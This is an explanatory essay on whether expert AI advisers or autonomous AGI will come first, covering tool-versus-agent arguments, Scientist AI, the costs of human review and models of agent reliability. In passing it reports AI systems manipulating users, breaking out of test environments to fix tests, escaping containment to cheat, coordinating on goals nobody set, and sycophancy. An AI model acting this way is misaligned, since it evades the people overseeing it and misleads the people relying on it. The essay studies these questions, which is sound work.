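# Artificial Experts or Autonomous AGI First: The Order of Arrival and Its Social Effects

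## What is an artificial expert, and how does it differ from autonomous AGI?

An artificial expert is an AI system that matches or beats human specialists on hard problems but relies on people to set the problem, check the answer and act on it. Autonomous artificial general intelligence (AGI) can work across domains and pursue long, open-ended goals without human direction at each stage. A program that tells a chemist which of ten thousand molecules is most likely to bind to a protein is an artificial expert, at least in that area of chemistry. A program that chose the disease, hired a laboratory to make the molecule and developed it into a medicine would be much closer to autonomous AGI.

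Artificial experts and autonomous AGI may both arrive, and the order matters. If artificial experts spread through hospitals, universities and firms years before autonomous AGI exists, people will have those years to adapt to machines that know more than they do, while still choosing the goals and doing the work themselves. They won't have that period if autonomous AGI comes first or at nearly the same time. Researchers disagree about which order is more likely, how long the gap might last and whether anyone should try to influence it, partly because they use the word "AGI" for quite different machines.

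### Depth, generality and autonomy

AI systems differ in depth, generality and autonomy, which people often conflate when they call machines "smarter." Depth is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, regardless of how well it does each one. Autonomy is how much it can do, and how much people let it do, between human decisions.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "levels of AGI" based on depth and generality. It divides depth into five levels: "emerging" (roughly an unskilled person), "competent" (the median of adults who have the skill), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "exceptional" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). It divides generality into only two categories, narrow and general. The paper classifies AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its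 amino acid sequence, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. It classifies ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as general but only "emerging". Two categories of generality are surely too few. *Narrow AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, treats generality as a matter of degree and describes language models as fairly general because text covers so much.

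Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from ability, running from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and "expert" to agent. They separate the two because greater ability makes more autonomy possible without making anyone grant it. Their "expert" label can be confusing, because at that level the AI drives the work while a person gives guidance or does subtasks. An artificial expert, as defined above, mostly sits lower on the scale, as a consultant that people call on. Their example of the "expert" level is protein folding, which fits badly, since the biologist picks the protein and decides what to do with the predicted shape.

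Four systems show how far the properties can come apart.

- **A chess program** is deep and narrow. During a game it consults nobody, so within the game it has all the autonomy there is, but nothing it does reaches past the board.
- **A driverless taxi** is narrow and autonomous. The passenger names a destination and the car makes every decision until the door opens, in streets full of people who break the rules. It can do nothing except drive, and driving is a skill that most adults have.
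- **A chatbot that proves theorems on request** is deep and fairly general, since the same system will also draft a contract or explain a poem. It has little autonomy. Somebody chose the theorem, and when the proof is finished the system stops.
- **A system that runs a company** needs all three. It has to be good at law, hiring, pricing and engineering, keep going for months, and notice for itself when a plan has failed.

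Of these systems, the chatbot is the artificial expert. The taxi shows that a system can be autonomous without being either highly intelligent or general, so asking which comes first makes sense only for autonomy that is also general.

### Why the overlap of all three counts as a class of its own

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", a single system with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, the property called depth above. Aguirre gives two reasons for treating systems that combine all three properties as a separate class, and uses them to argue for legal limits on such systems.

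One reason is economic. At present only humans combine the three, and that combination makes them effective. A system that lacks one of them can take over many tasks, but a person has to supply the missing part, whereas a system with all three could replace the person altogether.

The other reason concerns prediction and control. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee (anyone who could foresee them could beat it), but it reliably does nothing except play chess. With a general system, it is also hard to predict what kinds of things it will do. That is tolerable while the system only supplies information, because a person decides whether to act on it, but an autonomous system acts without that person. People therefore keep some control over a system that lacks any one of the three properties. A narrow system stays in its domain, a passive one waits for someone to act, and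 a weak one makes mistakes that people can catch. A system that is highly capable, general and autonomous has none of these limits.

The argument is good, though it draws a boundary through properties that vary by degree, and Aguirre himself grants that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others. He also supplies arithmetic that helps explain why depth alone does not bring autonomy. If a job takes 20 steps and a worker gets each one right 97% of the time, the chance of a flawless run is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. For 100 steps, it is about 5%. These are the odds of finishing the job only if every error ruins it, which isn't the case for a worker who notices and fixes errors. Catching one's own errors may therefore matter more for autonomy than greater skill at each step.

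Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. In March 2025 he listed no existing example. Autonomous AGI in the sense used above requires less skill. A system would qualify if it were about as good as an average professional at most things and could run long projects unaided.

Other definitions differ on whether AGI must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Morris and colleagues state that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". Under their definition, a machine that answered every question in every field superbly, but did nothing else, could be AGI. Aguirre would not count it as AGI, and in the vocabulary of this subject it is an extremely broad artificial expert. Such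 disputes are ongoing. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, disputed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.

An AI adviser is hardest to classify when people always follow its advice. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI oracles. The post questions whether such a system could fall much short of AGI. Read literally, Aguirre's definition implies that it does, because a person still acts. But autonomy is what a system does between human decisions, and an executive who approves its advice without thinking is barely making a decision. The same software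 could therefore count as an artificial expert in one firm and come close to running another, depending on how much thought executives give its advice.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "artificial expert" has no single agreed source. The word "expert" became familiar in computing through the expert systems of the 1980s, which gave specialist advice by following rules. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024) recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that programmers interviewed human specialists, tried to extract what they knew and wrote it as code.

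Collins (1990), in *Artificial experts*, argued that expert systems had a built-in limit, because nobody can reproduce in symbols what every community knows. On this view, expertise belongs to a social group before it belongs to any member, and newcomers absorb it by living and working among people who already have it. Ennals, in a contemporary review of the book, describes the project behind the argument, in which Collins and colleagues at the University of Bath built a system to teach people to grow semiconductor crystals. The project brought out the difference between extracting the rules of a craft and learning the craft. Collins thought that the unspoken part of knowledge caused insoluble trouble only if non-experts were to use the system, because a specialist can fill the gaps in the rules. This is already close to the present meaning of an artificial expert, a machine whose knowledge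 becomes usable because a competent person works with it.

Language models learn from an immense body of human language instead of from rules that someone else extracted, and Collins now accepts that this comes much closer to the way people absorb a culture. But Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the models still miss the spoken talk within closed groups of experts, where new science takes shape. In their main example, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One of them called it professionally done, but they left it alone. They had never heard of the journal or the author, found something off in the style, and considered attacks on relativity long out of date. Most of that judgement came from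 years in the field, and very little of it was in print for a model to learn.

This applies much more to young and unsettled knowledge than to the rest. Collins and Thorne themselves say that in some sciences, such as molecular biology, specialists agree so completely about methods that research becomes a matter of solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute there. Mathematics with formal proofs suits machines even better, since anyone can check such a proof by computer without any contact with mathematicians.

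A separate usage developed online. *Types of Artificial Intelligence* (Ban, 2017), a guest piece on a futurist website, proposed "less-narrow AI" for systems more general than Apple's Siri but not as strong as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Posts on LessWrong later called this middle stage "artificial expert intelligence", or AXI, meaning systems that can learn across a cluster of related tasks. Examples were DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered more than fifty games, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. According to the posts, people tend to assume that an impressive feat requires AGI, so they don't expect it before AGI. If a partly general system is enough, the feat arrives years earlier than they expected and catches them unprepared.

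The point about timing is sound, and it is a reason to expect at least some expertise to come early. But the term AXI describes a system's breadth. It doesn't specify who sets the goals or who acts on the results, so an AXI could run unattended for weeks.

### Three dates and the possible orders

"Arrival" needs to be defined as carefully as "AGI". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three dates. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products and routines. Transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

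The gaps can be long. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads almost at once through the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different things.

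A claim about order can concern any of the three dates, and it can also set one date for artificial experts against a different date for autonomous AGI. The possibilities that matter most for society are these:

- **The expert-first order.** Artificial experts are in wide use well before autonomous AGI exists. The time between the two arrivals is the interval.
- **The autonomy-first order.** Autonomous AGI arrives before expert systems have changed institutions much. This includes the case where both arrive almost together, and also the stranger one where the first autonomous generalists are mediocre at most things and expertise comes later.
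- **Experts only.** Autonomous AGI never arrives, or people decide not to build it, and the interval has no end.

One kind of case is hard to classify under these descriptions. Suppose every hospital and law firm uses artificial experts for eight years but keeps working much as before, and then autonomous AGI appears. The experts were in use first, but AGI still arrived before institutions had changed much. Anyone who claims that a long interval will give society time to prepare therefore has to show both that the interval will be long and that institutions will change during it.

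### The same drug, found in two ways

An artificial expert and an autonomous AGI differ in who makes the decisions, as the search for a new medicine shows. A company that wants a treatment for heart failure could use an artificial expert that is better than any human specialist at biology and chemistry. Or it could give an autonomous AGI a budget and tell it to reduce deaths from heart disease.

| Step | Who decides, with an artificial expert | Who decides, with autonomous AGI |
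|---|---|---|
| Choosing the disease | The company's managers | The system, within the aim it was given |
| Choosing the protein to act on | Biologists, from a list that the system ranks | The system |
| Designing the molecule | Chemists, who pick which of the system's designs to make | The system, which also orders the synthesis |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Scientists, who plan the tests and ask the system to interpret them | The system, which hires laboratories and drops or revises the drug |
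| Permission to test in people | Regulator and ethics committee | Regulator and ethics committee |
| Running the trial | Doctors and company staff, with the system's advice | The system, which manages sites and schedules; patients still choose whether to take part |
| Approval for sale | Regulator | Regulator |

An artificial expert can match an AGI's expertise in every field and still not automate scientific research as Sarma and colleagues define it, which requires covering the full process from hypothesis through experimental design to execution. Aguirre thinks artificial experts would be enough to speed up medicine, and argues for giving powerful tools to existing biologists, chemists and medical researchers. The full AGI he describes in a research hospital, by contrast, would manage the clinical trials as well as read the papers and design the treatments.

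Human decisions remain in the right-hand column because the law requires them. A government could require more of them, and could restrict a system to an advisory role even if it was fully capable of running the project. Autonomy also doesn't speed up every step. A trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years in both columns, and the AGI mainly saves the weeks between steps that people spend reading reports and holding meetings.

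Collins and Thorne's argument applies more to some rows of the table than to others. Designing a molecule to fit a known protein is close to a well-defined puzzle. Choosing the protein means deciding which published findings to believe, and biologists settle some of that in conversation, by knowing whose results tend to hold up. If an artificial expert were weak at this, the biologist working with it could compensate, but an autonomous AGI would have to acquire the judgement or ask for help.

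Suppose the animal tests show faint signs of liver damage. An artificial expert reports the signs and a toxicologist decides whether to go on, whereas an autonomous AGI decides for itself whether they matter. The first person to consider the question may then be a regulator, months later, reading a file the AGI put together.

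## Can an AI be an expert adviser without becoming an agent?

The toxicologist who judges those signs of liver damage may be working with a system with far more expertise in toxicology than she has. The expert-first order lasts only as long as people make the decisions. If expertise that deep brings agency with it, the interval between artificial experts and autonomous AGI will be short, however early the experts arrive. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2012, often without separating two questions: whether anyone can build an excellent adviser that only advises, and whether its owners would keep using it only for advice once it could do the work itself. Most arguments that expertise and agency won't stay separate are about what the owners would do.

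### Leaving out the last step

The best-known argument that an AI can be an expert adviser without being an agent came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute simply assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he could. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

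Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in one step of a program. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then displays A, along with its likely effects and the other high-scoring options, while the agent executes A. Wherever the calculation is a separate step, programmers can make the program display the result instead of executing it. The tool has no instruction to maximise P itself, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone into choosing A. D also stays fixed. If more data would help, the tool can list what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it.

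The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible superintelligent systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; sovereigns, which pursue broad aims on their own; and tools of Karnofsky's kind. An oracle can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Its operators can confine it to a "box", check the answers that are easy to check, and test a random sample of the rest. But an oracle may still have a goal, such as answering correctly, which is enough to cause trouble. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) lists the difficulties Bostrom saw. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or make the world easier to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give great power to whoever operated it.

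Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought that Karnofsky's tool had hidden dangers too. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he used Rubik's Cube to show how much a good planner has to do. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but no simple measure gives the distance between two positions. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by doing mathematics and writing code, so a planner that beats them at such problems must also be able to do original research, which makes it far more formidable than a route finder.

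Its advice would also be hard to check. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure a cancer, a biologist in 2012 could not have confirmed that the protein would fold as predicted, and a biologist today would have to ask AlphaFold, which is another machine. If the designers respond by scoring the system on how well users understand its plans, it will start to select explanations for their effect on people. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain and near, and the patient dies by suicide, which meets the request by ending the disease at no cost.

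None of this turns a planner into an agent, but it weakens the protection Karnofsky expected from human approval, since a person who cannot judge the advice approves it on trust. The patient's case is worse, but it arises only if the system chooses its answers based on what happens after someone reads them. Later proposals try to rule that out.

### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Different services would translate, do aerospace engineering, make plans, write software and develop new services. Together they could do whatever a single AGI could do, though agents would be just one kind of product among many.

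Each service performs a bounded task. A translator, for example, takes in a text, outputs a translation and then stops. Knowing psychology, history and geophysics might make it a better translator, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge to the text it was given. Developers do not train it to prefer one future state of the world to another, and training would penalize any computation it spent on a long-term scheme. Drexler also separates development from use, so customers get a stable product that its makers have tested for a specific purpose.

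Drexler applies the same thinking to advice. If an adviser's makers score it on whether the client's profits rise, it has a reason to manipulate the client into following its plan. If they instead score it on how well it forecasts the profit each option would bring if chosen, it gains nothing from the client's choice. This is a good answer to the case of the patient, although Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

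The harder problem for Drexler is coordination, because some of his services combine and direct others. One such service might take a goal, split it into tasks, call the right service for each, check the results and try again when something fails. It is a bounded service if it runs for an afternoon on a clear assignment, but if it runs for a year on the instruction to expand a company, with nobody making decisions in between, it is autonomous AGI under the definition used here, even though every component finishes its task and stops. Drexler writes that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. He shows convincingly that general ability doesn't require a single agent with goals of its own, but whether people keep directing the whole system depends on how long they let the coordinator run.

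### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed design for an adviser is "Scientist AI", from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system that takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is true. One part of it, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. The other part, the inference machine, averages over what those theories predict. For a question X, an answer Y and data D, it approximates

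P(Y | X, D) = Σₜ P(Y | X, t) · P(t | D)

where t runs over the theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data and if it is short, and each extra bit needed to write it down halves its starting probability. If two theories explain the animal tests equally well, and one gives a drug a 60% chance of harming the liver while the other gives it 2%, the system reports 31%. An ordinary neural network might settle on either theory and be overconfident.

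Bengio and colleagues analyse agency as combining intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. They keep the intelligence, restrict action to reporting probabilities, and try to remove goals. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters to fit a fixed data set, and never rewards it for what people do with an answer. The system keeps no memory between queries. Each consistent question has one correct probability, so, at least in the ideal case, the system cannot steer anyone by choosing among answers. A forecast can still change the event it concerns, as when a predicted election result influences voters. The group proposes asking instead for the probability in an imagined world where the forecast has no effect.

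Hidden goals could also enter through the theories. The 2025 paper argues that a theory containing a hidden goal would be longer than one without, and ten extra bits cut a theory's starting probability by a factor of 1,024. That helps only if the theory without the hidden goal fits the data about as well, and the group says this threat needs more research.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal version in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the training "consequence-invariant" because the effects of using a prediction never feed back into training. They also change how the system represents text. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe enters the data as evidence that the company made the statement, and the system estimates separately whether the product is safe. Their theorem is that, under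 stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm while a safety check screens its outputs, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Few possible predictors do that, and nothing in training favours them.

This is the best available answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation, but nobody has yet shown that such a machine works at the scale of the leading models. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper specifies requirements for converting text into evidence but doesn't supply a finished method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will serve first as guardrails that block risky actions by other companies' AI systems.

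### The adviser in a loop

Suppose that a Scientist AI works exactly as its designers hope, or that Karnofsky's tool does. It takes very little to make either one act. Consider a shopkeeper with 500 winter coats to sell by the end of March, and an adviser that can only write text. A programmer sets up the following loop:

1. Send the adviser the goal and a record of everything done so far, and ask for the next step.
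2. Carry out that step through the shop's website, email and bank account.
3. Add the step and its result to the record.
4. Go back to the beginning, unless the coats have gone or March is over.

On Monday the adviser suggests cutting the price by 10%. The program cuts it, and six coats sell. On Tuesday, with that result in the record, the adviser suggests writing to past customers, and by Friday the program has offered 300 coats to a wholesaler. The adviser still only writes text and remembers nothing between queries. The query contains the goal, the record serves as memory, and the shop's software carries out the actions. Together, the adviser and the loop are an agent, because they choose and take a sequence of actions towards a goal and adjust when something fails.

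Restricting the adviser to probabilities doesn't prevent this. The program can list twenty actions, query the adviser for the probability that the coats will sell after each one, and take the action with the highest probability. Karnofsky's separate steps make this easy, because anyone who can leave out the "execute" step can also add it back.

Bengio's group acknowledges in its 2025 paper that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. *AI Safety* recommends such an arrangement. For example, separate software might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences before the patch is installed. The shop's loop has no such check. Bengio and colleagues also warn that asking for plans can bring back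 some of the dangers of agents, because a plan likely to achieve a difficult goal may do so in a way nobody wanted.

The post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, including the tool itself. An honest adviser might therefore tell the shopkeeper to install the loop, even if it has no wish to run the shop, but the shopkeeper still has to agree. An adviser can easily become part of an agent once somebody wants one, but that is no reason to think it was secretly an agent before.

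### A thousand steps a day

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each step. Suppose that an AI running a larger business takes 1,000 steps a day and that a careful review of each takes ten minutes. The reviews would take about 167 hours a day. The firm would need 21 people working eight-hour days, who would cost about $10,000 a day at $60 an hour.

One reviewer checks 48 steps in a day. If she picks them at random and one of the 1,000 is disastrous, she has about a 95% chance of missing it. She could instead approve the steps in 20 blocks of 50, but then she either spends longer on each block or reads it less carefully. The system also takes 50 steps between human decisions instead of one, which by definition makes it more autonomous.

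Waiting for a human to review an AI's work also costs money. Gwern bases the economic case for agents on Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If the AI and the reviewer each take ten minutes over a step, removing the reviewer doubles the speed. If the AI needs only one minute, removing the reviewer makes the process 11 times as fast, and if it needs six seconds, 101 times. As the AI gets faster, the human check therefore takes up a larger share of the total time. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, no firm could stay profitable with many people in the process.

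People may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions and no longer needed to be grandmasters. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong move. Chess has an exact score, so everyone could see when the human had become a liability, but a hospital or a ministry would find that much harder to establish.

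Karnofsky argued that tools were the natural form of AI, because practically all existing software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without a person's approval. No owner wants to give approval every time a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. Gwern similarly argues that customers use route advice only because they want to get somewhere.

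These are strong arguments about what people will buy, though Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. Drexler goes further and argues that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight can add value. I expect the answer to vary with the work. Reviewing every decision would badly hurt a business that makes thousands of small, reversible ones a day. A drug company that makes 20 large decisions during a two-year trial loses little by spending a week on each, compared with what it would lose by choosing wrongly.

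### Does acting make a system more expert?

Gwern's other argument is that agency improves expertise itself. An agent can choose actions that help it learn and think better, such as deciding which parts of a problem need more computation, which database to consult, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. A pure tool makes its best guess from whatever data people gave it.

Choosing which data to collect can make a large difference. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to find that threshold to within a thousandth using tests that give clear answers. Testing doses at random takes on the order of a thousand tests. Testing the midpoint of the range, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on, takes ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern's example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's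 Go program, which reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

He also offers a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs exactly as well as a tool, and it can do better wherever actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Even with that assumption, the proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An artificial expert only has to match human specialists, which it can do even if some agent is better.

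Many of Gwern's "actions" also take place inside the computer. A network that decides how long to work on a question, or a Go program that plays itself a million times, can still wait for a person before anything happens outside. Even the toxicity tests don't need an autonomous system. The adviser names the next dose, a technician tests it, and the result goes into the next query, which takes ten human decisions in total. The benefit comes from choosing the experiment well, no matter who runs it. Bengio and colleagues plan to use Scientist AI in much this way. It would pick the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most, and people would run them.

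The argument is strongest for skills that a system can learn only through huge numbers of attempts in the world. Gwern mentions a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips to learn from, and nobody will approve each attempt by hand. An adviser that waits for people would end up less expert at such skills. The argument is weakest in fields such as mathematics, where the system can make and test its attempts entirely on a computer.

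### One model, sold as a chatbot and as an agent

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same language models as chatbots, which answer and then wait, and as agents, which work in a loop with access to files, websites and other software. The chatbots show that a system can have broad expert knowledge and still let a person decide what to do next. This supports Karnofsky's view, at least about how people can use such a system. But little stops people from turning the same models into agents, as Gwern and Yudkowsky would have predicted.

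It is less clear whether the model inside the chatbot is free of goals. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model that has learned only to predict text is not goal-directed, but the further training that turns it into a useful assistant typically makes it goal-directed. Even a model that only predicts text can imitate people who have goals. Gwern had thought the danger of agency inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent after learning only from text.

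*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training for effectiveness itself makes models behave more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio gives newer evidence in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), which describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

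Those systems had tools and assignments, so their behaviour doesn't prove that a chatbot has similar aims. But even chatbots that only give advice have a milder problem, sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Bengio and colleagues attribute it partly to training that rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Yudkowsky feared something similar from a system that selects its explanations by their effect on the user.

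The technical objection is therefore somewhat convincing for advisers built with current methods, but much less so for advisers in general. A Scientist AI might avoid the problem, but until someone builds one at scale, nobody knows whether it would match the expertise of models trained in the usual way. For now, to turn an expert chatbot into an agent, developers mostly need to run it in a loop, give it permissions, and make it reliable enough for the loop to be useful.

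## What decides whether expertise or autonomy comes first?

A programmer can write the loop that keeps a model running, and grant it permissions, in an afternoon. Making the model reliable enough to run unattended is much harder, and the order of arrival depends largely on the size of that difficulty. If present training methods produce good answers to hard questions more easily than steady work on long projects, expertise comes first. If the same training produces both, or if most useful projects need only modest skill, autonomy could arrive at the same time as expertise or before it.

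### Rewards that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task and strengthening the behavior that worked. This requires a reward, a number that measures how well each attempt went. For a verifiable task, such as a formal proof or code with tests, a program can compute the reward at almost no cost.

In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts at a theorem succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to know how to prove the theorem, and the developer can repeat the procedure with as many problems as the computers can handle.

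If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This happens often on long projects, because a model that would succeed once in a thousand tries fails all eight attempts more than 99% of the time. Attempts at long projects also take longer. A machine that needs ten minutes per proof can make over 4,000 attempts in a month, while an AI managing a shop produces only one month's accounts. Those accounts are a poor reward because they don't show which of several thousand decisions helped, or whether the result came from something else, such as the weather.

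This kind of training has improved models at coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It works less well when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time, as when choosing what to research next. The article describes tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

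Rewards that are easy to compute favour checkable work, which isn't quite the same as favouring expertise. A three-week software project can be verified if it has thorough tests, but a psychiatrist's one-hour diagnosis may never be confirmed. Such rewards should therefore lead to early autonomy in software as well as early expertise in mathematics. They favour expertise arriving first overall only because so much expert work consists of questions with definite answers, and so few long projects can be checked with a test suite.

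The effect may also weaken. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can easily increase a small expense tenfold, but it can't keep doing so as the expense becomes a large part of its budget.

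### What people wrote down, and what they find easy

A language model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins, and text also favours expertise. Textbooks, journals and court judgments record what specialists know, often with worked examples. Records of people running long projects are scarce. A company's annual report lists its managers' decisions but leaves out the options they rejected and how somebody noticed that a supplier was lying. Some of this is in emails, but they are mostly private. The rest was spoken, and Collins and Thorne found that the models' knowledge of physics also lacked what was shared in conversation.

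Another reason to expect uneven progress is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could match adults at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution shaped perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are rather bad at it.

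A machine that outdoes mathematicians before it can tidy a kitchen is therefore less strange than it looks. It is less clear how far Moravec's paradox applies to running projects. Sensing that a colleague has lost faith in a plan may well be the kind of long-evolved skill Moravec had in mind. Scheduling a two-year clinical trial is not that kind of skill, because our distant ancestors never had to do it and people today need lawyers, software and meetings to manage it. AI could therefore overtake people at that part of the work quite suddenly.

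### How errors add up

Even a system with all the necessary skills can fail at a long project because it has more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of this. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, with the work measured by how long a skilled person would take. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

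P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Take an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week.

| Success rate the user needs | Longest task that meets it |
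|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | about 13 hours |
| 90% | about 6 hours |
| 99% | about 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 3½ minutes |

On a project of 160 hours, roughly a month, the same agent succeeds about 6% of the time. It is an excellent assistant for someone who gives it half an hour's worth of work at a time and checks each result, but it will almost certainly disappoint someone who leaves it alone for the month. On this model, a system becomes a dependable expert well before it becomes a dependable agent, even though the underlying skill is the same. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

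Measured results differ from the model's predictions for both agents and people. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it four to six times shorter, which would give the agent in the table an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours instead of 13. People do better on long tasks than the model predicts. The human testers had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at recovering from their mistakes.

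In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant error rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*, which lets the rate change:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*)

A *k* of 1 gives the original model, and a lower value means errors become rarer as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6 and the same 40-hour horizon, the agent does better on the month-long project than in the original model, succeeding about 20% of the time, but it meets the 99% standard only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better still and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. The figure of 35 minutes is therefore an illustration. Ord calls horizons at the 99% level "deeply uncertain", although much useful work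 requires that reliability.

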